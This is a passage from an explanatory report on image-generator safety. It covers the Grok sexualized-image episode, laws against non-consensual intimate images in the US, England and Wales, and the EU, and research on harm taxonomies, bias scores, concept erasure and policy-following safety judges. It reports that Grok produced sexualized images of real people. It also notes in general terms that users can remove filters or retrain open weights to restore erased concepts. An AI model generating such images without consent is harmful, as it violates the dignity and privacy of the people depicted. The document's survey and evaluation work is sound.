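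AI Forensics found that the share of images on X with people in minimal attire fell from about half to below 10 percent by January 13 and 14. Much of that fall must have come before the announcement or at about the same time, so it isn't a clean test of the new rule. The figure also measures clothing, so swapping a bikini for a leotard might have lowered it without helping the person shown. On January 20, people could still use Grok to make sexualized images of individuals. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) described an investigation that found explicit material still on the platform.

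### Investigations still open

French authorities opened an investigation on January 2. On January 8, the European Commission extended an order requiring X to keep its internal documents about Grok until the end of 2026. On January 12, Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok, and the British communications regulator Ofcom opened a case against X. California's attorney general opened an investigation on January 14.

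The British case was still open when Ofcom updated *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) on October 14. By then, Ofcom had narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content, which includes intimate images made without consent. It had set aside the part about protecting children from pornography after X fixed a fault in its age checks. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10 percent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

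The European Commission was also still investigating in early December. The Digital Services Act, the European law on online platforms, requires X to assess the risks of its services every year. Vergnolle found that none of X's three reports had assessed Grok, and that one rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". She argues that Grok was either part of X's service or closely enough related that X had to include it. If she is right, the law already required X to look for the problem. She questions whether new bans will help if regulators don't enforce the rules they have.

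### Where the law draws the line

Legislators in the United States, Britain and the European Union have passed rules on generated intimate images since 2025. The American rule is in the *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025). The main British offences, which apply in England and Wales, come from the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* and the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*. The EU added its ban to its existing AI law through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*. The table covers the rules for pictures of adults.

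| | United States | England and Wales | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Prohibited act** | Publishing the image online | Creating or requesting the image; making or supplying a tool for it | Marketing or using an AI system that makes such images |
| **Protected person** | An identifiable individual | A real person who looks adult in the image | An identifiable person |
| **Kind of image** | An intimate image that looks authentic | An apparent photo or film of the person in an "intimate state" | A realistic image of intimate parts or explicit sexual activity |
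| **Role of consent** | The person didn't agree to publication | The person didn't agree, and the maker or requester had no reasonable belief that they did | The person didn't explicitly agree to that image |
| **Nudity required?** | Usually, but sexual acts and some images of sexual fluids also count | No, underwear or see-through clothing can be enough | Yes, unless the image shows explicit sexual activity |
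| **In force** | Offense since May 2025; platforms had until May 19, 2026, to set up a removal process | Images since February 6, 2026; tools since June 29, 2026 | Since December 2, 2026 |

The American law concerns publication, so a person who makes a fake nude of a colleague and shows it to nobody doesn't commit this offense. The law takes its definition of an intimate image from an older one, the U.S. Code's *Civil action relating to disclosure of intimate images*, which lists uncovered genitals, the pubic area, the anus and the female nipple. For an adult, a prosecutor must also show that the publisher intended or caused harm. The image must not concern a matter of public interest or show something the person had voluntarily exposed in public. Agreeing to have an image made doesn't count as agreeing to its publication.

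If the person shown is under 18, the American offense applies when the publisher meant to humiliate or otherwise mistreat the child, or to arouse someone, whether or not the child consented. Whatever the person's age, a platform that receives a valid request must remove the picture within 48 hours and make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies.

The British rules apply earlier, at the moment of the request. Someone who asks for such an image without the subject's consent can commit an offense even if the generator refuses. The *Sexual Offences Act 2003* defines "intimate state" to include breasts, buttocks or genitals that are bare, visible through transparent clothing or covered only by underwear. Apart from breastfeeding, it excludes anything "of a kind ordinarily seen in public". An image of someone in a transparent bikini would probably meet the definition. An ordinary bikini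 might not, because people wear them on beaches, although a sexual pose could bring the image within the definition.

The British offense concerning tools applies to anyone who makes or supplies a "thing" that a reasonable person would consider intended for producing such images. The thing can be a program, a service or "information in electronic form", which seems broad enough to include a file of model weights. Suppliers have a defense if they took all reasonable steps to prevent use without consent.

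The British government also wants platforms to do more. The *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies* (2026) describes a plan to make the creation and request offenses priorities under Britain's online safety law. According to the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Online Safety*, the *Crime and Policing Act* introduces a 48-hour removal duty. In September, Ofcom (2026) warned companies that they had only weeks left to put in place measures against illegal intimate images.

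The EU ban applies to AI systems and starts on December 2, 2026, as *The 2026 revision of the AI Act* confirms (Radel-Cormann, 2026). It covers a system if its purpose is to produce these images. It also covers a general-purpose generator if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards. The law's introduction gives examples of safeguards, including cleaning the training data, checking prompts and filtering finished pictures, and these cover most of the places where a developer can suppress a concept. A user breaks the rule only by setting out to make the prohibited material. Fines can reach €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover (Euronews, 2026).

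During the negotiations, AlgorithmWatch's *Addition to the AI Act* (2026) asked legislators to define consent precisely and leave out people who don't exist. The final text does both, so this ban doesn't cover the painter's nude of an invented woman. A separate ban on child sexual abuse material does cover wholly synthetic images, so it applies even when the child is invented, and nobody's consent can make such an image lawful.

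### A clothed picture can still be abuse

The EU ban does not cover the ordinary bikini pictures that drew attention to Grok if they show neither intimate parts nor explicit sexual activity. The American definition also excludes plain bikini pictures, and the British one may too. These laws add identity and consent to the definition of harm, but they mostly still require nudity or sexual activity.

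AI Forensics considers this focus too narrow. It cites bikini pictures and an edited photo that removes a Muslim woman's hijab. The edited photo could humiliate her even if it showed only her face and hair. Uncovered hair doesn't count as nudity in the usual tests or as an intimate part under the EU definition. A picture showing the hair of a woman who never covers it might harm nobody, so a general target such as "uncovered hair" would be a poor substitute for asking the person shown.

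Legislators also have a reason to keep the limit, because a ban on every unwelcome change of clothing could make satire and some fashion images illegal. The EU's legislators justify their restriction of free expression partly by its narrow scope, and they mention virtual try-on programs as a use that should remain possible. But a company can refuse to put strangers in bikinis even where the law would allow it, as X did.

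### What a generator would have to know

Four yes-or-no facts give a rough version of the rule that these laws share:

$$\text{block} = I \wedge \big[\,M \vee (R \wedge \neg C)\,\big]$$

$I$ is true if the picture is intimate, $M$ if the person appears to be a minor, $R$ if the person is real and identifiable, and $C$ if that person agreed. The symbols $\wedge$, $\vee$ and $\neg$ mean "and", "or" and "not". For the painter's nude, $I$ is true but $M$ and $R$ are false, so the rule allows it. For a fake nude of an adult colleague, $I$ and $R$ are true and $C$ is false, so the rule blocks it. Nudity suppression uses only a version of $I$ in place of the whole rule, so it treats the two pictures alike.

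A detector can estimate whether a picture is intimate, although legal definitions of "intimate" differ. It can also estimate apparent age, but people near 18 are hard to judge. The British offense concerning adult images treats the person shown as an adult if that is the picture's "predominant impression", even if some physical features look younger. To avoid mistaking children for adults, a developer will have to refuse some pictures of adults who look young.

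It is harder to tell whether the person is real. Some erasure methods already remove celebrities one by one, which may help when a prompt contains a famous name but does little for a private person whose face appears in an uploaded photo. The photo could also be synthetic, and an invented face can resemble a real person by accident. Checking every face against a database of the whole population would require collecting a huge amount of personal data and create a new threat to privacy.

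A cautious company can avoid the problem by treating every uploaded photo of a person as real, and either refusing all intimate edits or allowing them only after the person shown has consented. For systems built to make intimate images, the EU law's introduction calls for reliable ways to collect and demonstrate that consent. A service might compare the uploaded photo with a live picture of the user. This would show that users were editing photos of themselves, but it wouldn't help a photographer working with a consenting model, or stop someone who forced a partner to sit in front of the camera.

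A person may agree to one picture and not to another, or to a private picture and not to its publication, so checking for consent once isn't enough. A service would need to record what the person agreed to and consult that record again when someone shared the picture.

Published weights can't perform any of these checks alone. The model has no access to user accounts or consent records, and it can't determine where a photo came from. If a developer trained the model to require a statement of consent, anyone could type one. A separate program could perform the checks, but users could remove it, as they can remove a filter.

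The case for erasing nudity from published models is stronger if a model can't distinguish people who agreed to be shown nude from people who didn't. Making nudity harder to produce for everyone then protects some of those who never agreed, although the model may still generate an image of a colleague in a bikini without their consent.

The EU law allows for such differences between open and closed systems. Measures to correct misuse must be reasonable for the particular system and the way its provider released it, and the law's introduction mentions open-source releases. The rule for general-purpose systems applies when people can produce the prohibited images without "significant technical modification". Regulators will have to decide whether a small amount of extra training that restores an erased concept counts as significant. A user who would find that training difficult may be able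 to download the result from someone else.

### Deceptive pictures of public figures

Identity and consent also matter in non-sexual pictures. On December 3, 2026, the European Commission announced in *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) that Meta had probably failed to protect Facebook and Instagram users from scam advertisements. Some of the ads used AI-generated or altered content to impersonate public figures and falsely suggest they had profited from an investment. Meta can still contest the finding.

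A fraudulent advertisement might show a well-known businessman in a suit, smiling beside a chart. The same picture could appear in an advertisement that he had agreed to and whose claims were true. The harm comes from the false endorsement and the money people lose by believing it.

Requiring consent for every picture of a public figure would block legitimate satire. Cartoonists don't ask politicians for permission, and a picture of a minister asleep on a pile of unpaid bills can be legitimate political comment. A realistic version of the same scene can mislead voters if someone presents it as a news photograph. A generator may receive the same prompt in both cases, and someone may add the misleading caption later in a different program. The Commission therefore suggests measures at the point of publication, such as verifying who is behind an advertisement.

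## What do broader definitions of safety include, and how well do they work?

The laws on intimate images apply to only one kind of picture, but researchers have broadened the definition of safety in other ways. Some write longer lists of harms or measure patterns that appear only across many pictures. Others record how differently people judge the same picture, or have a model apply a written policy.

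### Longer lists of harms

*T2ISafety* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2025) expanded the definition of safety to 12 tasks with 44 categories, compared with seven categories in I2P. Six tasks concern toxic content: sexual material, hate, humiliation, violence, illegal activity and disturbing images. Three, grouped under privacy, cover public figures, identity documents and intellectual property. The remaining three measure how evenly a model represents genders, ages and races.

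The researchers gathered about 70,000 prompts, and ten people labeled 68,000 real and generated pictures. Two people labeled each picture, and a third joined when they disagreed. The researchers used these labels to train ImageGuard, a vision-language model that classifies pictures as safe or unsafe and identifies the category of harm.

In a test with 2,669 of the prompts, ImageGuard classified 82.6 percent of SDXL's pictures from toxic prompts as safe, compared with 56.8 percent for Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 60.0 percent for Stable Diffusion 3. On the privacy prompts, it classified 34.0 percent of Stable Diffusion 3's pictures as safe, compared with 47.7 percent for version 1.4. This may be because the newer model draws more recognizable celebrities and logos.

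The researchers also tested suppression methods on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with the toxic prompts. The table gives the percentage of pictures that ImageGuard rated as safe.

| Method | Sexual | Hate | Humiliation | Violence | Illegal activity | Disturbing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 39.1 | 54.3 | 53.2 | 42.8 | 78.6 | 47.9 |
| ESD | 72.7 | 68.1 | 60.9 | 45.8 | 80.0 | 57.8 |
| Unified Concept Editing | 77.1 | 70.5 | 63.5 | 67.3 | 82.0 | 65.9 |
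| Safe Latent Diffusion | 81.9 | 64.8 | 64.9 | 55.9 | 81.3 | 63.5 |
| MACE | 89.9 | 80.2 | 82.9 | 76.1 | 82.3 | 68.2 |

Every method made its largest gain on sexual content. ESD raised the share of safe images by almost 34 percentage points for sexual content, but by only 3 for violence.

The longer list also includes harms that are harder to recognize, so a broad definition can cover a harm well before anyone can measure it accurately. On the researchers' own test pictures, ImageGuard's F1 score was 0.930 for sexual content, 0.619 for hate and 0.469 for humiliation. F1 combines the share of real cases that a detector finds with the share of its alarms that are correct, and a perfect detector scores 1. ImageGuard's results for humiliation are therefore much less reliable than its results for sexual content.

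Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *T2I-RiskyPrompt*, drew up a different list, with 14 subcategories under pornography, violence, disturbing content, illegal activities, copyright and politics. They generated pictures from 12,251 prompts with Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX. People then removed the prompts whose pictures didn't show the intended risk, leaving 6,432. For each remaining prompt, annotators wrote down which visible elements made the pictures risky, and a vision-language model later used these notes to judge new pictures.

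The test generates two images from each prompt and counts the prompt as a safety failure if either image is risky. This gives a higher failure rate than counting images individually. If each image independently had a 50 percent chance of being risky, the failure rate for prompts would be 75 percent.

PixArt-α, an openly released generator, produced a risky picture for 20.8 percent of the prompts about explicit pornography and 92.8 percent of those about weapons and conflict. The researchers infer that its developers had suppressed pornography and largely neglected other harms. Stable Diffusion 3 had the highest average rate of the eight models, at 92.3 percent, but the researchers had selected the prompts partly for their success in producing risky pictures with that model. HiDream, which was not used to select the prompts, averaged 90.3 percent.

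Some of the new categories don't correspond to a single concept that a model could unlearn. A cartoon mouse and a shoe company's logo can both raise intellectual property problems, but they look little alike. In tests on Stable Diffusion 1.4, Unified Concept Editing lowered the rate of copyrighted content from 82.6 to 54.5 percent, while SPEED raised it slightly, to 85.4 percent. TRCE, which edits both the text side and the image side of the model, lowered it to 15.7 percent, and ordinary pictures still matched their captions almost as well as before.

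MACE's lead in the first table may again come partly from broken pictures. In tests by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, using MACE against four kinds of unsafe content lowered the score for how well ordinary pictures match their captions from 30.97 to 25.08, the worst of the methods tested.

### What company policies contribute

Both lists come largely from companies' rules, but they differ in what they cover. Li, Shi and colleagues used regulations and the terms of OpenAI, Midjourney, Amazon, Stability AI and Google. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues compared the policies for DALL-E 3, Midjourney, Stable Diffusion and FLUX with those of Microsoft, Meta and Google. T2I-RiskyPrompt has categories for political figures and political metaphors but none for unequal representation, while T2ISafety covers representation and includes politicians only among its public figures. Li, Shi and colleagues acknowledge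 that their list neglects misinformation such as deepfakes.

Company rules protect the company as well as the people a picture might harm. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues give three reasons for their categories: content may offend users, expose companies to legal liability, or provoke public controversy. A drawing of a famous cartoon character may create a legal risk for the company without endangering anyone. A political cartoon may provoke controversy because it makes a fair point. Researchers who turn company policies into a safety benchmark therefore treat the company's interests as part of safety.

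The same rule also has different effects depending on how a developer releases a model. OpenAI can check each request against its policy and then check the finished picture, and its system card reports blocking rates for hate and other content as well as for sexual content. The developer of FLUX.1-dev publishes the weights, so many people run the model where the developer can't check requests or pictures. FLUX's usage policy was one of the seven on which T2I-RiskyPrompt was based, yet the model produced risky pictures for 95.5 percent of the explicit pornography prompts. That figure is inflated because FLUX was used to help select the prompts, but a usage policy doesn't change what the model can generate.

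### Ninety-five men in a hundred pictures

Gender imbalance is a harm that exists only across a set of pictures, so a safety target for individual pictures can't measure it. Suppose a generator produces 95 pictures of men and 5 of women from 100 uses of the prompt "a chief executive". Each picture is harmless, since many chief executives are men. A detector that judges one picture at a time would rate all 100 as safe, as it would for 50 men and 50 women. To give the first set a worse score, it would have to penalize pictures of men, so even a single portrait of a male executive would count as partly unsafe.

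Li, Shi and colleagues therefore measure how far the shares of different groups in a set of pictures are from equal. If $P_i$ is the share of group $i$ and there are $n$ groups, their fairness score is

$$F = 1 - \frac{H(P)}{\log n}, \qquad H(P) = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} P_i \log P_i$$

$H(P)$ is the entropy of the shares. It reaches its maximum, $\log n$, when all $n$ groups are equally common, and is zero when only one group appears. The score therefore runs from 0 for equal shares to 1 for a single group. For the chief executives, $H(P)$ is 0.199 and $\log 2$ is 0.693, so the score is 0.71. A split of 70 to 30 would give 0.12.

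The prompts for this test describe people by traits, appearance, activities or illnesses rather than by occupation. Stable Diffusion 1.5 scored 0.002 for gender, which is almost perfectly even, but 0.286 for race. PixArt-α scored 0.833 for race, which is roughly the score for a set in which 95 percent of the people belong to one of five racial groups and the rest are split equally among the other four.

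Such a score can also hide a pattern. If a model draws 50 nurses as women and 50 executives as men, the combined set scores 0 because the shares are equal, although each half would score 1. The score doesn't show which gender is overrepresented either, so 95 women and 5 men would also get 0.71. Equal shares are only one possible standard, and they don't suit some subjects, such as nuns in a convent. Another standard is the actual proportions in a profession, but these differ between countries and change over time.

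Suppression can reduce an unequal pattern without removing it. In the "japanese body" test, the share of nudes was over 75 percent for Japan and 35 percent on average. When Schramowski and colleagues repeated the test with a strong setting of Safe Latent Diffusion, the share fell to 12.0 percent for Japan and 9.25 percent on average.

After suppression, Japan's rate fell from more than twice the average to about 1.3 times the average. But countries with high rates before suppression still tended to have high rates afterward. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.52, where 1 would mean an unchanged order and 0 no relation. A count of nudes alone would show a reduction of about three quarters but miss the remaining differences between countries. Suppression helped here because the unequal treatment took the form of nudity, but it would not have changed the images of chief executives.

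### Erasing a cat can change who "a person" is

Suppression can also create imbalances of its own. Wei, Nakashima and Garcia (2025), in *EMMA*, tested five erasure methods on 206 concepts, and for 45 of these they checked whether the edit changed how the model draws people. They used sets of matching prompts, such as "a person walking down a street while holding an umbrella" and the same sentence with "a woman" or "a man". If $s$ is the similarity between two pictures, their gender score is

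$$B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[s\big(x_i^{\text{person}}, x_i^{\text{man}}\big) - s\big(x_i^{\text{person}}, x_i^{\text{woman}}\big)\Big]$$

A positive score means that the model represents "a person" as more like a man than a woman. If the average similarity is 0.80 to the pictures of men and 0.78 to the pictures of women, the score is 0.02. The researchers did the same for ethnicity, with White people as the reference group.

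The original Stable Diffusion 1.4 had a gender score of 0.005. ESD raised this to between 0.007 and 0.014, depending on the kind of concept erased. All four methods tested on this model raised the score when used to erase the seven I2P categories, with results between 0.006 and 0.011. An edit meant to make the model safer may therefore have made its default person slightly more male.

But the evidence is weak. Wei and colleagues write that ESD consistently amplifies both gender and ethnic bias, but in their table only the gender score rises. The score for Black people fell from 0.031 to between 0.024 and 0.028, and the score for Asian people stayed the same or fell. ESD's gender score hardly changed on a second measure, reported in the supplement to *EMMA*, that compares the structure of pictures instead of their meaning. The gender test also used only 15 sets of prompts with ten pictures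 per prompt, so small differences could be due to chance.

Averages can still hide clear changes in individual cases. The supplement reports that after erasing "clock" in one edit and "cat" in another, pictures for neutral prompts visibly resembled the pictures of men more than those of women, although the numerical differences were below 0.1 for "clock" and modest for "cat". A test that checks only whether cats have disappeared and dogs remain would not detect this change in how people are depicted.

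### Privacy and copied pictures

Privacy can also depend on facts outside the picture. An image of a real driving license with a readable address might expose someone, but it can look the same as an image of an invented person's license, which exposes nobody. Detecting an identity document is therefore a useful warning but can't establish that anyone's privacy is at risk.

Erasure works fairly well for famous people whose names are in the prompt. In tests by Wei and colleagues, a celebrity detector failed to find the named person in 10.3 percent of the original model's pictures and in 99.7 percent after Unified Concept Editing. With ESD, the figure was 96.8 percent, but the share of recognizable pictures of similar celebrities fell from 82.2 to 68.6 percent.

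A generator may also reproduce a training picture almost exactly. If the original was a private medical photo, the copy would look like any other medical photo. Someone could recognize it as a copy only by comparing it with the training data, which people who download a model often don't have. Erasing a name or a logo doesn't address this risk, because the copied picture may contain neither.

### How a written policy becomes a verdict

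A fixed list of categories also takes little account of context. A picture of a breast examination belongs in a medical course but perhaps not in an app for small children. *LlavaGuard* (Helff, Friedrich and colleagues, 2024) addressed this with vision-language models that check a picture against an adjustable policy. Experts labeled the training pictures with a safety rating, a category and a reason. Users can exempt a category or change its rules, but the nine categories are fixed.

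Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *PolicyShiftGuard*, tested how well such judges respond when the policy changes. To produce the correct answers for their test, they separated what a picture shows from what a policy allows:

1. Three vision-language models answer factual questions about a picture, such as whether it shows exposed genitals, a real weapon or a medical setting. The majority answer counts.
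2. A policy for each of seven categories of risk, such as nudity, violence or personal information, applies a fixed rule to these facts and either passes or blocks the picture.
3. The picture is unsafe if at least one of the seven policies blocks it.

If $A_c(x)$ stands for the facts about picture $x$ in category $c$, and the rule $f_{c,p}$ of policy $p$ returns 1 for "block" and 0 for "pass", the result is

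$$\text{unsafe}(x) = \max_{c}\; f_{c,p}\big(A_c(x)\big)$$

For the breast examination, the facts are "exposed breast: yes" and "medical setting: yes". A policy for medical education allows the picture, and a strict family policy blocks it. The facts are the same under both policies, so anyone who disagrees with a verdict can see whether it came from a mistake about the picture or from the rule itself.

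The judges in the test receive only the picture and the written policies. The test has 265 pictures, each paired with seven or eight sets of policies on average. Nearly all are safe under some sets and unsafe under others. About half of the correct answers are "unsafe", so guessing would score about 50 percent. The score in the table's last column gives a judge credit only for correctly changing its verdict when the policy for the same picture changes.

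| Judge | Accuracy, first group of policies | Accuracy, second group | Policy-change score |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 88.0 | 90.0 | not measured |
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B | 86.3 | 69.9 | 72.1 |
| Gemini-3-Flash-Preview | 70.1 | 78.3 | 50.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 66.6 | 68.9 | 45.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61.1 | 53.5 | 18.8 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 52.0 | 50.7 | 1.6 |

Llama Guard 4, a model built for safety checks, did little better than guessing and almost never changed its verdict correctly. PolicyShiftGuard, which the researchers trained on pairs of policies that require different verdicts on the same picture, came close to human accuracy on the first group, whose policies resemble those in its training. On the second group, which was new to it, its accuracy fell by 16 points, and Gemini did better. A company that rewrites its policy can't assume that a model trained on the old policy will apply the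 new one correctly.

These are deliberately difficult cases near the boundary of a policy, so accuracy on everyday pictures should be higher. The general-purpose models date from the first half of 2026 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. The official answers also depend on what three AI models identified in the pictures. All three agreed on 97.5 percent of the facts, but they could share a mistake. The people in the table disagreed with the official answer about 11 percent of the time, and the official answer may be wrong in some of those cases.

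Even with a written policy, some harms are still harder to see than others. Piao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail*, trained a judge by rewarding verdicts that fit the policy it was given. On an existing collection of unsafe pictures, the judge had the best overall score in their comparison, but it scored 89.0 for sexual content and only 50.6 for hate.

*Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* uses a judge of this kind with four verdicts: safe, partly unsafe, fully unsafe, and not relevant to the prompt. The last verdict prevents a model from getting a good safety score by generating meaningless noise, which NudeNet and Q16 often classify as safe.

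### When people disagree about a picture

A policy still leads to one verdict for everyone, whereas *Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025) keeps the disagreement between people as part of the data. Its dataset, DIVE, contains 1,000 prompts with the pictures they produced: 450 with possible bias, 300 explicit and 250 violent. The pictures come from a public challenge in which people tried to get generators to produce unsafe results, and the researchers preferred cases on which raters trained in safety policy had disagreed.

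The raters came from 30 groups, formed by combining two genders, three age ranges and five ethnicities. After careless raters were excluded, 637 people remained. Each rated about 50 pictures on a five-point scale, once for how harmful they found the picture themselves and once for how harmful they thought others would find it. People from 20 to 30 of the groups rated each picture.

Overall agreement among the raters was only 0.24 on a scale from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect). The researchers had looked for divisive pictures, so agreement would probably be higher on an ordinary sample. Still, averaging such ratings into one "correct" label discards much of what the raters reported.

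The differences between large groups were real but small. The probability that a woman would give a higher harm score than a man was 0.55, where 0.5 would mean no difference. It was 0.57 for Black raters compared with White raters, and 0.503 for the youngest raters compared with the oldest. These gaps narrowed when people rated the harm to others.

Combinations of traits were sometimes more informative than single traits. Black raters aged 18 to 27 agreed with one another about 39 percent more than they agreed with people outside their group, compared with only 4 percent for all raters aged 18 to 27. But group membership predicts an individual's rating poorly, so a developer shouldn't assume that one member speaks for the rest.

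The disagreement mattered most for pictures with possible bias. The policy raters, LlavaGuard and another automatic judge, ShieldGemma, all agreed that 307 of the 450 bias cases (68 percent) were safe, compared with 38 percent of the explicit cases and 35 percent of the violent ones. Judged against the ratings from the 30 groups, all three missed bias much more often than explicit content. The researchers suggest that recognizing bias requires more cultural knowledge. They didn't know the policy raters' backgrounds, so they can't tell whether the difference comes from training or experience.

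An average rating can hide a group's objection. As a simplified example, suppose one person from each of the 30 groups rates a stereotyped picture. The six Black raters give it a 5, and the other 24 give it a 1. The average is (6 × 5 + 24 × 1) / 30 = 1.8, so a rule that blocks pictures with an average of 3 or more would allow it. Rastogi and colleagues simulated a similar situation with five randomly drawn raters at a time. South Asian, Latinx and Black raters would each have flagged 24 to 28 bias cases that a panel drawn from everyone else would probably have called safe.

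A developer could report the spread of ratings as well as the average, and send a picture for review when one group objects strongly. It could also spend more of its budget where raters' backgrounds matter most, using larger and more varied panels to judge possible bias than to judge explicit pornography. For a disputed picture, a service might offer a warning or a user setting instead of applying a single rule. The developer would still have to decide which objections should lead to a block, but these steps would make that decision visible.

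Collecting such ratings is expensive. Paying 637 raters $22.50 each cost more than $14,000, or about $14 per picture. The researchers tried a cheaper substitute by telling a small vision-language model to answer as a member of a given group. This instruction raised the correlation between the model's ratings and those of the real group from 0.02 to 0.23, still far too low for the model to replace people. A larger model or one trained on the ratings might do better.

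### The price of breadth

Automatic judges cost less than people but still need a lot of computing at scale. Song and colleagues measured about 6 seconds per verdict for Gemini and 0.16 seconds for PolicyShiftGuard. At 4 billion pictures a week, the volume OpenAI reported in November 2026, Gemini would need about 39,000 checks running at once and PolicyShiftGuard about 1,100. The comparison is rough because the two ran on different hardware, but the difference explains why companies want small specialized judges even when larger ones adapt better to new rules.

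Over-blocking also grows with the number of categories. Suppose each category wrongly blocks 1 percent of harmless pictures, and the mistakes are independent. A system with seven categories would then block 1 − 0.99⁷, or about 7 percent, of harmless pictures, and one with 44 would block about 36 percent. Real mistakes overlap, so the true figures would be lower, but they would still rise as categories are added. Giving each of DIVE's 30 groups a veto would have a similar effect.

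Most benchmarks would not show how often a safety method blocks harmless requests. *InGuard* (2026) notes that most release only risky prompts and label the types of risk but not their severity. Six-CD also includes ordinary captions and risky prompts with the unwanted concept deleted, but neither kind specifically tests harmless requests that come close to being risky. When Zhang, Zhang and colleagues combined four filters, the average rate of risky results fell from 79.0 to 8.9 percent. All their prompts were risky, so the test didn't measure how many harmless requests, such as those for anatomy lessons or war photographs, the same filters would block.

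Broad wording also gives power to whoever writes the policy. Piao and colleagues applied five policies to the same set of pictures, half of them edited to remove something unsafe. None of the pictures was unsafe under the most permissive policy, while 59 percent were under the strictest, which prohibits any picture of a kiss. Another policy bans whatever harms "social morale and spiritual well-being", a phrase that could cover a sad painting or a photograph of a protest. The researchers deliberately made some policies extreme to test whether a judge follows instructions that conflict with common sense. But a judge that passes this test would also enforce a government's ban on pictures of its critics.

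Schramowski and colleagues recognized in 2022 that people could use techniques like theirs for censorship, and urged anyone using Safe Latent Diffusion to state which content it suppresses. The first Stable Diffusion filter did not meet that standard because its list of concepts was secret. A written policy is easier to publish than a list of vectors, and users can understand it without special tools. They could see, for example, that a service bans pictures of kissing, though they might still have no say in the rule.
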